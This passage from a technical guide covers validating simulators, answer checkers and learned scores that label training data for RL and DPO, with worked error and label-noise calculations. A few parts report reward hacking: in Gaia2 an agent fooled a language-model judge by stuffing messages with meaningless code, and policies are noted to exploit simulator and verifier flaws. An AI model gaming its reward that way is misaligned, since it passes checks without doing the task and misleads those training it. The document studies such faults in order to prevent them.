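Coarse grids are also attractive for labelling because a training set may need thousands of simulations. In the tutorial's example, each coarser grid has a quarter as many cells. With the same safety factor, the error band grows from about ±0.001 on the finest grid to ±0.0035 on the middle one and ±0.012 on the coarsest. The coarsest grid would therefore need a sixteenth as many cells as the finest, but only gaps above about 0.024 would give safe labels.

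A physics engine's time step can also change the label. Under Li and colleagues' 20-degree cut-off, an object that tilts by 19.8 degrees in one simulation and 20.3 degrees with half the time step gets a different label in each. A simulation of a falling object may not converge smoothly enough for Richardson extrapolation, but a script can still run each object at two time steps and drop those whose label changes.

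Learned simulators and predictors are harder to verify. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) points out that most neural networks have no known rate at which their error should shrink. There is also no general rule for enlarging a network as the data grow, and error often stops falling because training fails to find better weights. Developers usually measure only the error on held-out test data, which Jakeman and colleagues consider insufficient.

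They recommend retraining the network on different samples of data and from different random starting points, then reporting how much the error varies. They also suggest a test similar to the manufactured solution, which involves generating artificial data from a network with random weights and checking whether training on those data recovers that network's predictions.

The same approach could help with labels from a learned predictor, such as the one that estimated solubility for ether0. Developers could train several copies and keep a pair of molecules only if the copies agree on which dissolves better. This would remove labels that depend on chance in training, but not errors caused by a bias in the data that all the copies share.

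### Testing a checker that has no equations

ASME (2026) lists standards for simulations of solids, fluids, nuclear power systems and medical devices, but none for a program that marks mathematics answers. An answer checker has no grid to refine and no expected rate of convergence. Developers can still test one by taking an output whose correct verdict they know and changing it when they also know how the change should affect the verdict.

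If the answer key has "1/2", a checker should accept "0.5", "2/4" and "1/2" followed by a full stop. It should reject "1/3" and also "1/2 or 1/3". Xin's audit rewrote reference answers in ways that should not change the verdict. Before training, it is at least as important to test changes that should reverse the verdict, because they reveal wrong answers that would earn the reward.

Testing a checker on altered answers has no natural end, because one that handles a thousand of them correctly may still mishandle the next unfamiliar format. Roache argues that code verification, by contrast, eventually finishes, much as the proof of a theorem does, because a program either is or is not second-order accurate.

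Fuzzing, which means automatically generating many awkward inputs, at least broadens the search. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed three kinds of verifier: a mathematics answer checker, a code tester, and a checker for tool calls, in which a model names a tool and its settings in JSON, a structured format. Ray wrote a deliberately faulty version and a strict version of each, ran both on the same outputs, and looked for outputs that only the faulty version accepted. Ray then added fixes one at a time. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that still passed.

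| Verifier | Faulty version | After each added fix |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83% | Require a marked final answer: 23%; reject contradictory answers: 23%; tighten the numerical tolerance: 0% |
| Tool calls | 87% | Check the tool's name: 75%; check the settings' values: 37%; reject extra fields: 25%; reject duplicate fields: 12%; require exactly one JSON object: 0% |
| Code | 55% | Require the function to return the right value, not just print it: 26%; add hidden tests: 0% |

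Two later fixes to the code tester, a check on the function's name and a time limit, caught nothing that the earlier fixes had missed. They may still be useful, because the effect of each fix depends on which ones came before it.

The high starting rates don't show how common such faults are in real training, because Ray planted the faults and designed inputs to expose them. A verifier that rejected everything would also have earned the perfect final scores on the main tool-call and code tests, because those tests contained no correct outputs. A separate code test included 4 correct programs and 16 wrong ones. The strict version judged all 20 correctly, while the faulty version accepted them all.

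Ray also ran some of the cases through existing open-source tools. One of them, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong mathematics outputs. All ten contained the right value but did not mark it as the final answer. These are false positives if the prompt requires a marked answer, but accepting them may be reasonable if the prompt requires only the right value.

A second checker, built on the algebra program SymPy, accepted none of the 60 wrong answers. Ray presents this as a trade-off because the second checker accepted fewer outputs overall, 40 out of 100 compared with 50 for math-verify. In this test, however, there was no trade-off, because both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers and the other ten that math-verify accepted were false positives.

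jsonschema, a tool that checks the structure of JSON data, accepted none of 80 bad tool calls, but it had failed to read any of them. Fuzzing reports should therefore give separate counts for outputs the verifier could not read and outputs it read and rejected.

Ray tested how easily a search could find the planted faults. The search used only the verifier's reward, and in all 100 mathematics trials and all 100 tool-call trials it took at most four tries to find a wrong output that passed. It chose from a fixed set of templates, and Ray did not train a language model. The result suggests that a policy would find these faults quickly, but it can't show which other faults a policy might find.

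### Gaia2's tests of its own verifier

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested a more complicated verifier on real outputs in *Gaia2*, a benchmark in which AI agents use simulated phone apps to do things such as send messages and book cabs. The verifier compares every action that changes something in the apps with a reference sequence written by people. It requires exact matches for details such as which email the agent replied to, and also checks the order and timing of actions. A language model judges free text such as the body of an email, so the system is only partly a verifier in the strict sense.

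Froger and colleagues altered the reference sequences in ways that should or should not change the verdict. Under the verifier's rules, for instance, swapping two independent actions should not change the verdict, but moving an action before one it depends on should. These tests were quick to run, but the team acknowledges that the tests catch only problems someone has anticipated, and that altered reference sequences may not resemble what agents do.

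The team labelled 450 agent runs by hand. The verifier's verdict matched the human label 98% of the time, with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. A language model that judged whole runs against a written list of the same criteria matched the human label 72% of the time, with a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.83. These figures imply that about a third of the runs succeeded, which gives a Youden's J of roughly 0.95 for the verifier and 0.5 for the language model alone.

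Froger and colleagues wrote the verifier's instructions using Llama 3.3 70B. Replacing that model inside the verifier with either Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 lowered recall from 0.95 to 0.89, so the verifier rejected about twice as many successful runs. Developers should therefore repeat the tests whenever they change a component, even if the new one is a stronger model.

Reinforcement learning exposed a fault in an early version of the verifier. In tasks where the agent only had to send the user an answer, it learned to fill the message with increasingly complicated code that contained no useful information but overwhelmed the language-model judge, which accepted it. Adding a check on the style of the message stopped this. Testing the verifier on hand-labelled runs from ordinary agents could easily miss such a fault, because agents that haven't trained against the verifier are unlikely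 to write such messages.

### A correct program with the wrong rule

A program that passes all these tests may still apply the wrong rule. AIAA's *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998), from American aerospace engineering, does not count comparing a simulation with the real world as part of verification.

Gaia2's verifier fails an agent that sends a message through the Messages app if the reference sequence used Chats, even if the user would have been happy with either. The verifier is designed to work this way, so debugging would not change it.

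Roache nevertheless argues that verification should come before any comparison with experiment. A program with a bug can match the measurements under the conditions tested, especially if the comparison uses only a total, such as the heat flowing through a whole surface. Its developers may then believe they have validated their equations, when they have validated the equations and an unknown mistake together. The faulty rod program could easily pass such a comparison, because with eight intervals it comes within 0.3% of the right temperature.

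## Checking that the verifier's ranking matches reality

Once a simulator has passed verification, validation can test its rankings against measurements. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) adopts a US Department of Defense definition under which validation determines how accurate a simulator is. The accuracy required depends on the use. A simulator accurate enough to predict which toy figures will topple may be far too crude to compare two bridges.

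Engineers often plot the simulated and measured results on one graph and look at how close the curves are. Oberkampf and Trucano call this inadequate. They want numerical estimates of the error in both the simulation and the measurements, and experiments designed specifically to validate the simulation, with the test conditions recorded in detail.

### Comparing one result with one measurement

ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (V&V 20, 2009) gives a method for such a comparison. In *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, Coleman, who chaired the committee that wrote the standard, traces the method to a US Navy research programme of 1996–2000 on whether engineers could rely on flow simulations to design the next generation of ships.

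The comparison error $E$ is the simulated value $S$ minus the measured value $D$. It mixes four separate errors:

$$E = S - D = \delta_{\text{model}} + \delta_{\text{input}} + \delta_{\text{num}} - \delta_D$$

Validation is about $\delta_{\text{model}}$, which comes from wrong or missing physics. The other three come from inaccurate inputs, from the numerical solution and from the measurement. Nobody knows their exact values, but engineers can estimate how large each is likely to be. If the estimates are independent, they combine as a root sum of squares:

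$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_D^2}$$

Suppose hot water cools as it flows through a tube with metal fins. The simulation gives an outlet temperature of 62.0 °C and a thermometer reads 60.5 °C, so $E$ is +1.5 degrees. The thermometer's uncertainty is 0.3 degrees and the numerical uncertainty, from a grid study, is 0.2. The flow rate is uncertain by 2%, and each 1% changes the simulated temperature by 0.3 degrees, which makes the input uncertainty 0.6. Then

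$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.7$$

If the errors follow a bell curve, the model error lies within $E \pm 2u_{\text{val}}$ with about 95% confidence. Here that range is +0.1 to +2.9 degrees, so the simulation probably overestimates the temperature. Engineers can also use the calculation to decide what to improve. Halving the numerical uncertainty would reduce $u_{\text{val}}$ only to 0.68, while halving the uncertainty in the flow rate would reduce it to 0.47. The standard also uses a finned-tube heat exchanger as its example, and repeats the comparison after adding heat transfer across the joint between fin and tube to the model.

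When $E$ is much larger than $u_{\text{val}}$, the model error is probably close to $E$. When $E$ is smaller, the comparison cannot separate the model error from the other errors, which is easy to mistake for a good result. If the thermometer were uncertain by 3 degrees, for example, $u_{\text{val}}$ would be about 3.1, and the same 1.5-degree difference would look unremarkable only because the experiment was poor.

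The interval still has to be compared with a tolerance. The National Academies' *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) bases that tolerance on the model's intended use. At this flow rate, the evidence is enough for an engineer who can accept an error of 5 degrees, but not for one who needs the temperature to within 1 degree.

The simple formula fails if the simulation and the measurement share an error. For example, an experimenter may use a flow meter and the change in water temperature to calculate how much heat the water lost. If the meter is faulty and the simulation uses the same flow reading, both values will be wrong in related ways and can agree because of the shared error. Developers who test a verifier have the same problem if their "real" result depends on the software or sensor that produced the label.

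### How much evidence a use requires

V&V 20 covers how to measure accuracy but not how much testing is enough. A later ASME standard for medical devices, V&V 40 (2018), bases the amount of evidence required on the risk of a wrong decision. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) extends that approach for companies that submit simulations to the agency.

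Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist who presented the guidance in a webinar, divides it into nine steps. A company first states its question of interest, which should be about the real world and fairly narrow. For example, it could ask whether the device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected load, but "Is the device safe?" would be too broad. The company then states the context of use, meaning what the simulation will contribute to the answer and what other evidence will count.

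The third step assesses model risk, which grows with how much the decision relies on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The company uses the model risk to set a target for each kind of evidence. For a laboratory test, the lowest level might be one sample, the next a few samples, and the highest enough samples to support a statistical conclusion. In the remaining steps, the company plans the evidence and argues that it will be sufficient, carries out the work, judges the results against the plan and writes a report.

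The guidance does not specify how much credibility a given submission needs, so a person still has to judge that. It also excludes purely machine-learning models, so it would cover a physics engine but not a learned solubility predictor like the one used to train ether0.

Neither ASME nor the FDA wrote these documents with training labels in mind. The table applies the same reasoning to two hypothetical labelling jobs. In one, a simulator labels designs for 3D-printed figurines. In the other, it labels runs by a robot that lifts hospital patients.

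| | Figurines | Patient-lifting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Will this figurine stand on a level shelf? | Will this lift keep the force on the patient below a safe limit? |
| Use of the simulator | Choose the more stable of two designs | Choose the gentler of two lifts |
| Other evidence before use | Someone sees whether each print stands | Engineers test the trained robot on a dummy |
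| Result of a repeated error | Wasted plastic | Injury |
| Reasonable validation | A few dozen prints, including some near the cut-off | Measured forces for many body sizes and lifting speeds, repeated after training |

In both jobs, one wrong label among thousands barely affects the trained model. A repeated error, such as a simulated mattress that is too soft, is more dangerous because the policy can learn to depend on it. The dummy tests reduce the simulator's influence on the final decision because engineers can still reject a bad policy. Testing the robot on a simulated dummy with the same mattress would reduce that influence much less.

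### Why labels need a test of order

A preference label depends only on which score is higher. Suppose a script prefers the heat exchanger with the lower outlet temperature. If designs A and B have true temperatures $T_A$ and $T_B$ and the simulation's errors are $e_A$ and $e_B$, the simulated gap is

$$S_A - S_B = (T_A - T_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

An error that is the same for both designs cancels when they are compared. A simulation that overestimates every design's temperature by 20 degrees would label every pair correctly. A simulation that is 1 degree too high for one design and 1 degree too low for the other can reverse their order if their true temperatures are less than 2 degrees apart. V&V 20's comparison would make the second simulation look far better, although the first produces better labels.

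Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, designed a measure of order for SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing robot policies. They want SIMPLER to preserve the ranking of policies, even if it gets their success rates wrong. Their measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), finds every pair of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order and records the difference between their real success rates:

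$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{simulator misorders } i \text{ and } j]$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and the last factor is 1 for a misordered pair and 0 otherwise. The MMRV is the average of each policy's worst violation, and zero is the best score. The table gives made-up results for three policies and two simulators.

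| Policy | Real success | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 55% |
| C | 45% | 25% | 40% |

Simulator X ranks B and C in the wrong order, but their real success rates differ by only 5 points. The worst violations for A, B and C are 0, 0.05 and 0.05, which average to an MMRV of 0.033. Simulator Y ranks A and B in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 30 points, so its MMRV is 0.20. Y has the worse MMRV even though its success rates are off by only 13 points on average, compared with 30 for X.

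Familiar measures of correlation are less suitable here. Spearman's rank correlation gives both simulators the same score because each reverses one neighbouring pair, and it doesn't account for how much the reversal matters. Pearson's correlation is higher for X (0.93 versus 0.32), but it measures how well the results fit a straight line, so it can fall below 1 even when a simulator ranks every policy correctly. When all the policies perform about equally well, small random differences can also change it sharply.

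MMRV also has a weakness, because it can never exceed the spread of the real success rates. If every policy succeeds between 50% and 55% of the time, a simulator that ranks them exactly backwards still scores no worse than 0.05. A low MMRV is therefore hard to interpret unless the spread is reported with it.

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) compares averages over many runs, while a training label usually compares two individual runs. Suppose a simulator gives the wrong verdict on 30% of runs at random. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time in the real world would appear to succeed 54% of the time, and one that succeeds 40% of the time would appear to succeed 46%. With enough runs, the simulator would rank the two policies correctly and its MMRV would be zero, even though 30% of its verdicts were wrong. To validate labels, developers have to repeat individual pairs of runs in the real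 world and count how often the simulator's order holds.

### Simulated and real robots

SIMPLER imitates two real robot setups closely enough for comparison, without copying every detail. Li, Hsu and colleagues replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it followed nearly the same path as the real one. They also put photographs of the real background behind the simulated scene and covered the simulated objects with textures from photographs, so that the simulated images would resemble the real ones.

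The researchers then ran several openly available policies in both simulation and the real world, for about 1,500 episodes in total, and found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance. The simulator also reproduced some of the policies' sensitivity to changes in the scene. The researchers do not propose replacing real trials completely, because they expect any simulator to be an imperfect substitute.

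Later results were less consistent. *AutoEval* (2025) found that SIMPLER sometimes matched real performance well, for instance on opening a drawer. But a policy called Open-π0 did very badly at putting a toy eggplant in a simulated sink, though it often succeeded with the real one. *AutoEval* concludes that SIMPLER's accuracy depends on the policy, because each policy may react differently to the remaining unrealistic details in the simulation. This kind of error can change how two policies rank, because those details may lower one policy's score more than the other's.

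Developers can also score a policy without running it, by measuring how closely its actions match recorded demonstrations. This score did even worse in *AutoEval*'s tests. Policies that matched the demonstrations better tended to perform worse on the real robot, so a script that used the score to choose between them would tend to pick the worse one.

*AutoEval* automates the trials on real robots. It reduced the time people spent on evaluation by more than 99%, and its rankings closely matched those from trials run by people. Real robots are much slower than simulated ones, but using them avoids errors in simulated physics and leaves only errors in how the system judges each trial.

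Developers have also begun to test policies inside world models, neural networks that generate video of what would happen next. Wan and colleagues call the crucial requirement outcome preservation, meaning that the generated run succeeds or fails as the real run would have. If a network shows a robot grasping a cup that the real robot would have dropped, the policy looks better than it is. In one system they describe, people rate generated videos for task success and realism, and a vision-language model learns to reproduce the ratings. These ratings are weaker evidence than SIMPLER's paired trials because the rater has no real run to compare with and has to guess what the robot would have done.

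### Predicted and measured protein binding

Protein design offers unusually good evidence on how well scores rank candidates, because laboratories have tested thousands of designs. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cell. Researchers use structure-prediction networks to predict how a new binder and its target fit together, and use the network's confidence in the contact between them as a binding score. Like ether0's solubility predictor, this score is fixed and automatic but depends on learned weights.

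Overath and colleagues collected 3,766 tested designs for 15 targets in *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (2025) and compared scores by average precision. This metric ranks the designs by score, takes the share of binders among the designs up to and including each binder, and averages those shares. If the binders among five designs rank first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. A random order gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of all designs that bind. The best single score, ipSAE, had an average precision 1.4 times that of a commonly used alternative, although performance varied by target. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (2023) had already found variation between targets in older data.

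A newer test used previously untested designs. In Shanehsazzadeh (2026), *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Anthropic's AI models designed binders, ranked 30 for each target in each campaign, and sent them unchanged to two laboratories. Of 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 bound. Within a target, the combined score of three prediction networks had an average precision of 0.52, compared with 0.31 by chance. The models' own ranking, which also drew on written criteria for diversity and risk, did no better than this score.

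Designs that bound their targets were concentrated near the top of the rankings. Across 41 rankings, 49% of the first-placed designs bound, compared with 44% of the top five and 28% of all designs. Suppose a script pairs the first-placed design with a random one from the same list and labels the first-placed design as preferred. If the two results were independent, about half the pairs would tie in the laboratory, with both designs binding or both failing, and the label would be right in about 72% of the rest. This is only a rough estimate because success rates differed so much between targets. Such labels would be informative but much less reliable than a proof checker's.

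The score barely distinguished targets for which nearly all designs failed from one for which most worked. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein bound it, and only 3 of 90 bound the target BBF-14. Median scores for both were about 0.7, just below the 0.72 for VEGF-A, which 54 of 90 designs bound. A script would still have ranked the 90 failed designs for maltose-binding protein and produced preference pairs from them, although none was better than another at binding. Testing a few designs for each target would reveal the problem.

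The laboratory results are also uncertain, which corresponds to $u_D$ in V&V 20. The two laboratories used different methods, and their initial readings agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. No score could agree with both laboratories on every design, so some of a score's apparent errors may be measurement errors. Scores are also difficult to compare between studies. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to inconsistent evaluation protocols and proposes a standard one.

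Designers may need more than a reliable prediction of binding. In a competition described in *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*, teams designed binders for use in engineered immune cells. Organisers selected designs by whether the cells multiplied in response to the target, which requires more than binding. Of the 12,000 designs, 707 passed, and team success rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%. The organisers found filters that would have nearly doubled the success rate, but they chose them after seeing the results. *Beyond Structure and Affinity* (2026), which reanalysed the competition's data, concludes that scores based on structure and binding strength do not reliably predict which designs will succeed. In the FDA's terms, a score that works for predicting binding needs new evidence before anyone uses it to predict cell activation.

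### The objection that validation is impossible

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can establish the truth of a model of a natural system. Its main example is the promise "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." Finding the speaker at home does not prove that it is raining, because the speaker may have stayed in for another reason. Likewise, a model that matches the data may still be false.

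Several different models can produce the same results, and two mistakes in one model can cancel out. Modellers also tend to adjust their models until they fit the data. They often tune a model on half the data and test it on the other half, but Oreskes and colleagues observe that the test usually leads to more tuning, so the second half is used for calibration too. They accept that agreement with many varied observations makes a model more likely to be sound, which they call confirmation and regard as always partial.

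Practitioners reply that they are not trying to prove their models true. Oberkampf and colleagues ask how accurate a model is for a stated use, and the National Academies ask whether its error falls within a tolerance. Roache (1998) adds that one can validate a calculation or a range of calculations, but not a whole program. He later wrote a book against the philosophical objection, blaming it on a misuse of Karl Popper's view that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. The dispute is partly about what "validation" means. In *Testing ecological models* (1996), Rykiel found that some ecologists described validation as essential and others as impossible.

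The practical reply is right that a preference label does not require true equations, only the correct order of the outputs that the script compares. But cancelling errors are still a problem under the practitioners' definition, because they can produce the right order in one set of cases and the wrong order in another.

Suppose a real block has a mass of 2 kg and a coefficient of friction of 0.3 with the table, but a simulator gives it a mass of 1 kg and a coefficient of 0.6. The force needed to keep it sliding is about 5.9 newtons in both cases, so slow pushing trials would not reveal the error, however many were run. Lifting the block takes 9.8 newtons in the simulator and 19.6 in reality, so a gripper that can lift only 15 newtons would pick it up in the simulator but not from the real table.

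### Outputs outside the tested range

ASME's teaching module distinguishes the validation domain, the conditions under which a model was tested, from the intended-use domain, the conditions under which people will use it. A prediction between tested points is an interpolation, and one beyond them is an extrapolation. If a traffic model has to handle rush hour, the module recommends testing it on rush-hour data rather than data from a quiet Sunday morning. V&V 20 is stricter, since its estimate of model error applies only at the conditions of the experiment.

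Training a policy changes the outputs that the verifier has to score, so it is hard to specify in advance which outputs to test the verifier on. Suppose the robot with the 15-newton gripper pushes the block in 95% of its early runs and tries to lift it in the other 5%. The simulator scores every push correctly and every lift incorrectly, so a comparison with real trials gives an accuracy of 95%. If lifting is quicker and gets a higher score, training makes it more common. Once the robot lifts in 60% of runs, the same simulator's accuracy is 40%. The original trials correctly measured accuracy on the early runs, but they would have to include many more lifts to predict this drop.

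This is why SIMPLER's strong correlation says little about training. Its policies learned from real data, so they had no opportunity to adapt to the simulator's mistakes. Li, Hsu and colleagues themselves cite work by Kadian and colleagues, who noted that navigation policies trained in simulation may exploit its imperfections. A developer who wants to train on SIMPLER's verdicts would need new real trials with policies from several stages of that training. (A few such trials can also help to correct the simulated scores.)

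The protein scores suggest how much accuracy can fall even without retraining a model. Before the new designs existed, Shanehsazzadeh tested the combined score on 3,532 of the older designs that Overath and colleagues had collected. Its average precision was 0.66, although only 11% of those designs bound. It fell to 0.52 on the new designs, which the AI models had selected largely by this score. A larger share of the new designs bound, which should have made a high average precision easier to reach. But selection had removed most of the low-scoring designs and left designs with similar scores, which are harder to rank correctly. The targets also differed, so selection may not account for the whole drop. A combination of seven networks not used in that score reached 0.57 on the new designs, perhaps because it had not helped to select them or because it combined more networks.

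## How score errors become wrong labels and weaker models

A scoring error doesn't always produce a wrong label, and a wrong label doesn't always harm the model. The damage depends on how the error carries from score to label to model, and sometimes to the next model. The calculations below apply to errors that the policy doesn't learn to trigger, such as numerical error in a simulation or a wrong entry in an answer key.

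### From a noisy score to a reversed pair

Suppose output A is truly better than output B by $d$ points, and the verifier's score for each contains some error. The script labels the pair the wrong way round if B's error exceeds A's by more than $d$. If both errors follow a bell curve with mean zero, standard deviation $s$ and correlation $r$, their difference has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, so

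$$P(\text{reversed}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-d}{s\sqrt{2(1-r)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. This is the same form as Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice, an alternative to the Bradley–Terry formula, so a noisy verifier makes mistakes in much the same pattern as an inconsistent person. The table gives worked examples for $s = 0.7$.

| True gap | Reversed if errors are unrelated ($r = 0$) | Reversed if errors are mostly shared ($r = 0.8$) |
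|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 13% |
| 1 | 16% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 2% | less than 0.001% |

With a gap of 1, shared errors cut reversals from 16% to 1.2%, even though each score is as inaccurate as before. Developers can use this by scoring both outputs under the same conditions, such as the same grid, time step and random seed.

Shared errors don't help if the verifier systematically favours one kind of output. Suppose A is truly better than B by 1 point, but the verifier overrates B by 1.5 points relative to A, on top of its random errors. It reverses 69% of such pairs when the random errors on A and B are uncorrelated ($r = 0$) and 87% when $r = 0.8$. The rate rises because shared errors cancel in the comparison, which leaves less random error to offset the bias.

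Requiring a minimum margin between scores reduces random reversals but leaves less data. If every pair has a true gap of 1 and the errors are unrelated, keeping only pairs with a measured gap of at least 1 lowers the share of reversed pairs from 16% to 4% but discards nearly half the pairs.

### From accept or reject to a pair

A pass/fail verifier produces a different mix of mistakes. Suppose it accepts 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones, and the script pairs an accepted output with a rejected one. If 30% of the model's outputs are good, then out of 1,000 outputs the verifier accepts 270 good and 35 bad, and rejects 30 good and 665 bad. An accepted output is therefore good 88.5% of the time, and a rejected one is bad 95.7% of the time. About 85% of pairs are in the right order and only 0.5% are reversed. The other 15% pair two good outputs or two bad ones, so neither order is right.

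The table repeats this worked calculation for a model that rarely succeeds and one that rarely fails, with the same verifier.

| Good outputs | Right order | Reversed | Both bad | Both good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% | 73% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 85% | 0.5% | 11% | 4% |
| 98% | 16% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 84% |

In every row, the verifier's J is 0.85 and correctly ordered pairs outnumber reversed ones by 171 to 1, but the share of pairs with no useful training signal changes. A verifier that labels a capable model's outputs well can therefore be a poor source of labels for the same model on hard prompts.

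On those prompts, false positives matter far more than false negatives. With 2% good outputs, eliminating all false negatives would reduce the share of pairs with two bad outputs only from 73% to 71%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would reduce that share to 21%.

When a verifier accepts one of two equally bad outputs at random, the resulting preference pairs do limited harm because their effects on the policy mostly cancel. But the bad outputs it accepts often share a flaw, such as a rounding mistake within the verifier's tolerance. DPO then repeatedly makes that mistake more likely.

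### How J scales what the model learns

In RLVR the policy learns from the scores directly, without pairs, and J measures how much of the signal survives random errors. Let $a$ be the share of good outputs the verifier accepts, $b$ the share of bad outputs it accepts, and $p$ the share of the policy's outputs that are bad. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average reward is

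$$q = a(1-p) + bp = a - Jp, \qquad J = a - b$$

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the usual RLVR algorithm, measures each reward against its group's average. A good output scores $a - q = Jp$ above the average and a bad one scores $J(1-p)$ below it, so the gap between them is exactly $J$. A verifier that accepts half of all bad outputs raises the average reward, but GRPO subtracts that average, so only the gap matters.

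GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which makes the gap $J/\sigma$. From this, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the share of bad outputs changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of good output and one kind of bad,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If J is positive, bad outputs become rarer. If it is zero, nothing pushes the policy either way, and if it is negative, bad outputs take over. As with preference pairs, a policy that never produces a good output ($p = 1$) cannot start to learn.

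They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly corrupting the test results. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Bad outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
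| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results match the predicted directions. In the last row, training with a verifier only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed nearly all the model's ability. Part of that loss may come from the training software, which gives no reward to answers over the length limit and so may have lowered J further.

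The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because $\sigma$ depends on the kind of error. At the starting success rate of 12.8%, the formula gives a signal 52% as strong as a perfect verifier's if all errors are false negatives, but only 23% as strong if all are false positives. False negatives should become the more harmful error late in training, when most outputs are good and false negatives create most of the unwanted variation. Rad and colleagues cite their late-training formula as support for the result in the table, but the formula predicts the opposite, that progress is faster without false negatives.

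According to their theory, any verifier with a positive J also eventually trains the model to the same accuracy, and noise only slows the training. The experiment was too short to test this. After two passes through the data, the runs with a J of 0.3 had gained two to three points, compared with eight for the clean run, and few developers can keep training indefinitely to close that gap.

The prediction also changes if training includes a KL penalty, as the *Tulu 3* recipe does. The policy settles where the pull of the reward balances that of the reference model, and a lower J weakens the pull of the reward. Suppose the reference model is right half the time and the penalty is strong enough that training with a perfect verifier settles at 82%. By Rad and colleagues' formula, training with a verifier that errs 25% of the time in each direction would settle at about 70%, however long it continued.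 Gupta and Joshi report a study by El Mansouri and colleagues that used such a penalty and a fixed budget. In that study, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Some of that loss may have occurred because the study left out clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change an answer's probability.

### Correcting DPO for wrong labels

If chance reverses each preference label with probability $\varepsilon$, developers who know $\varepsilon$ can correct the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, call their corrected version rDPO. If $L$ is the ordinary DPO loss for the label as recorded and $L'$ is the loss for the opposite label, rDPO uses

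$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L'}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose 20% of labels are reversed and the policy currently gives the truly better answer an 80% chance of winning. The ordinary DPO loss is 0.223 when the label is right and 1.609 when it is wrong, which averages 0.500. The corrected losses are −0.239 and 2.072, which average 0.223, the same loss that clean labels would give. The average corrected loss equals the clean-label loss for any policy and any reversal rate $\varepsilon$ below one half.

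The correction removes the bias but can't restore the lost information. The estimation error grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so matching the accuracy of clean data takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, or 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate and 25 times at 40%. The denominator $1-2\varepsilon$ is again J, here for a verifier that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in both directions.

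In one test by Chowdhury and colleagues, a model continued film reviews and a separate sentiment classifier scored how positive the continuations were. With clean labels, DPO averaged 0.99. With 40% of the labels reversed at random, DPO averaged 0.88 and rDPO still averaged 0.99. Conservative DPO, an older correction, averaged 0.83, which was worse than no correction. Conservative DPO adds a share of the opposite label's loss, while rDPO subtracts it. Adding it makes the policy less confident but doesn't remove the bias.

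This test suited rDPO because the researchers had made every label equally likely to be wrong. With real verifiers, some labels are more likely to be wrong than others. In the first table above, one verifier reverses 31% of pairs with a true gap of 0.5 and 2% of pairs with a gap of 2, so no single $\varepsilon$ is right for both. rDPO also doesn't identify which labels are wrong. It makes the update from every pair larger, including the reversed ones, and relies on the correct pairs to outweigh them.

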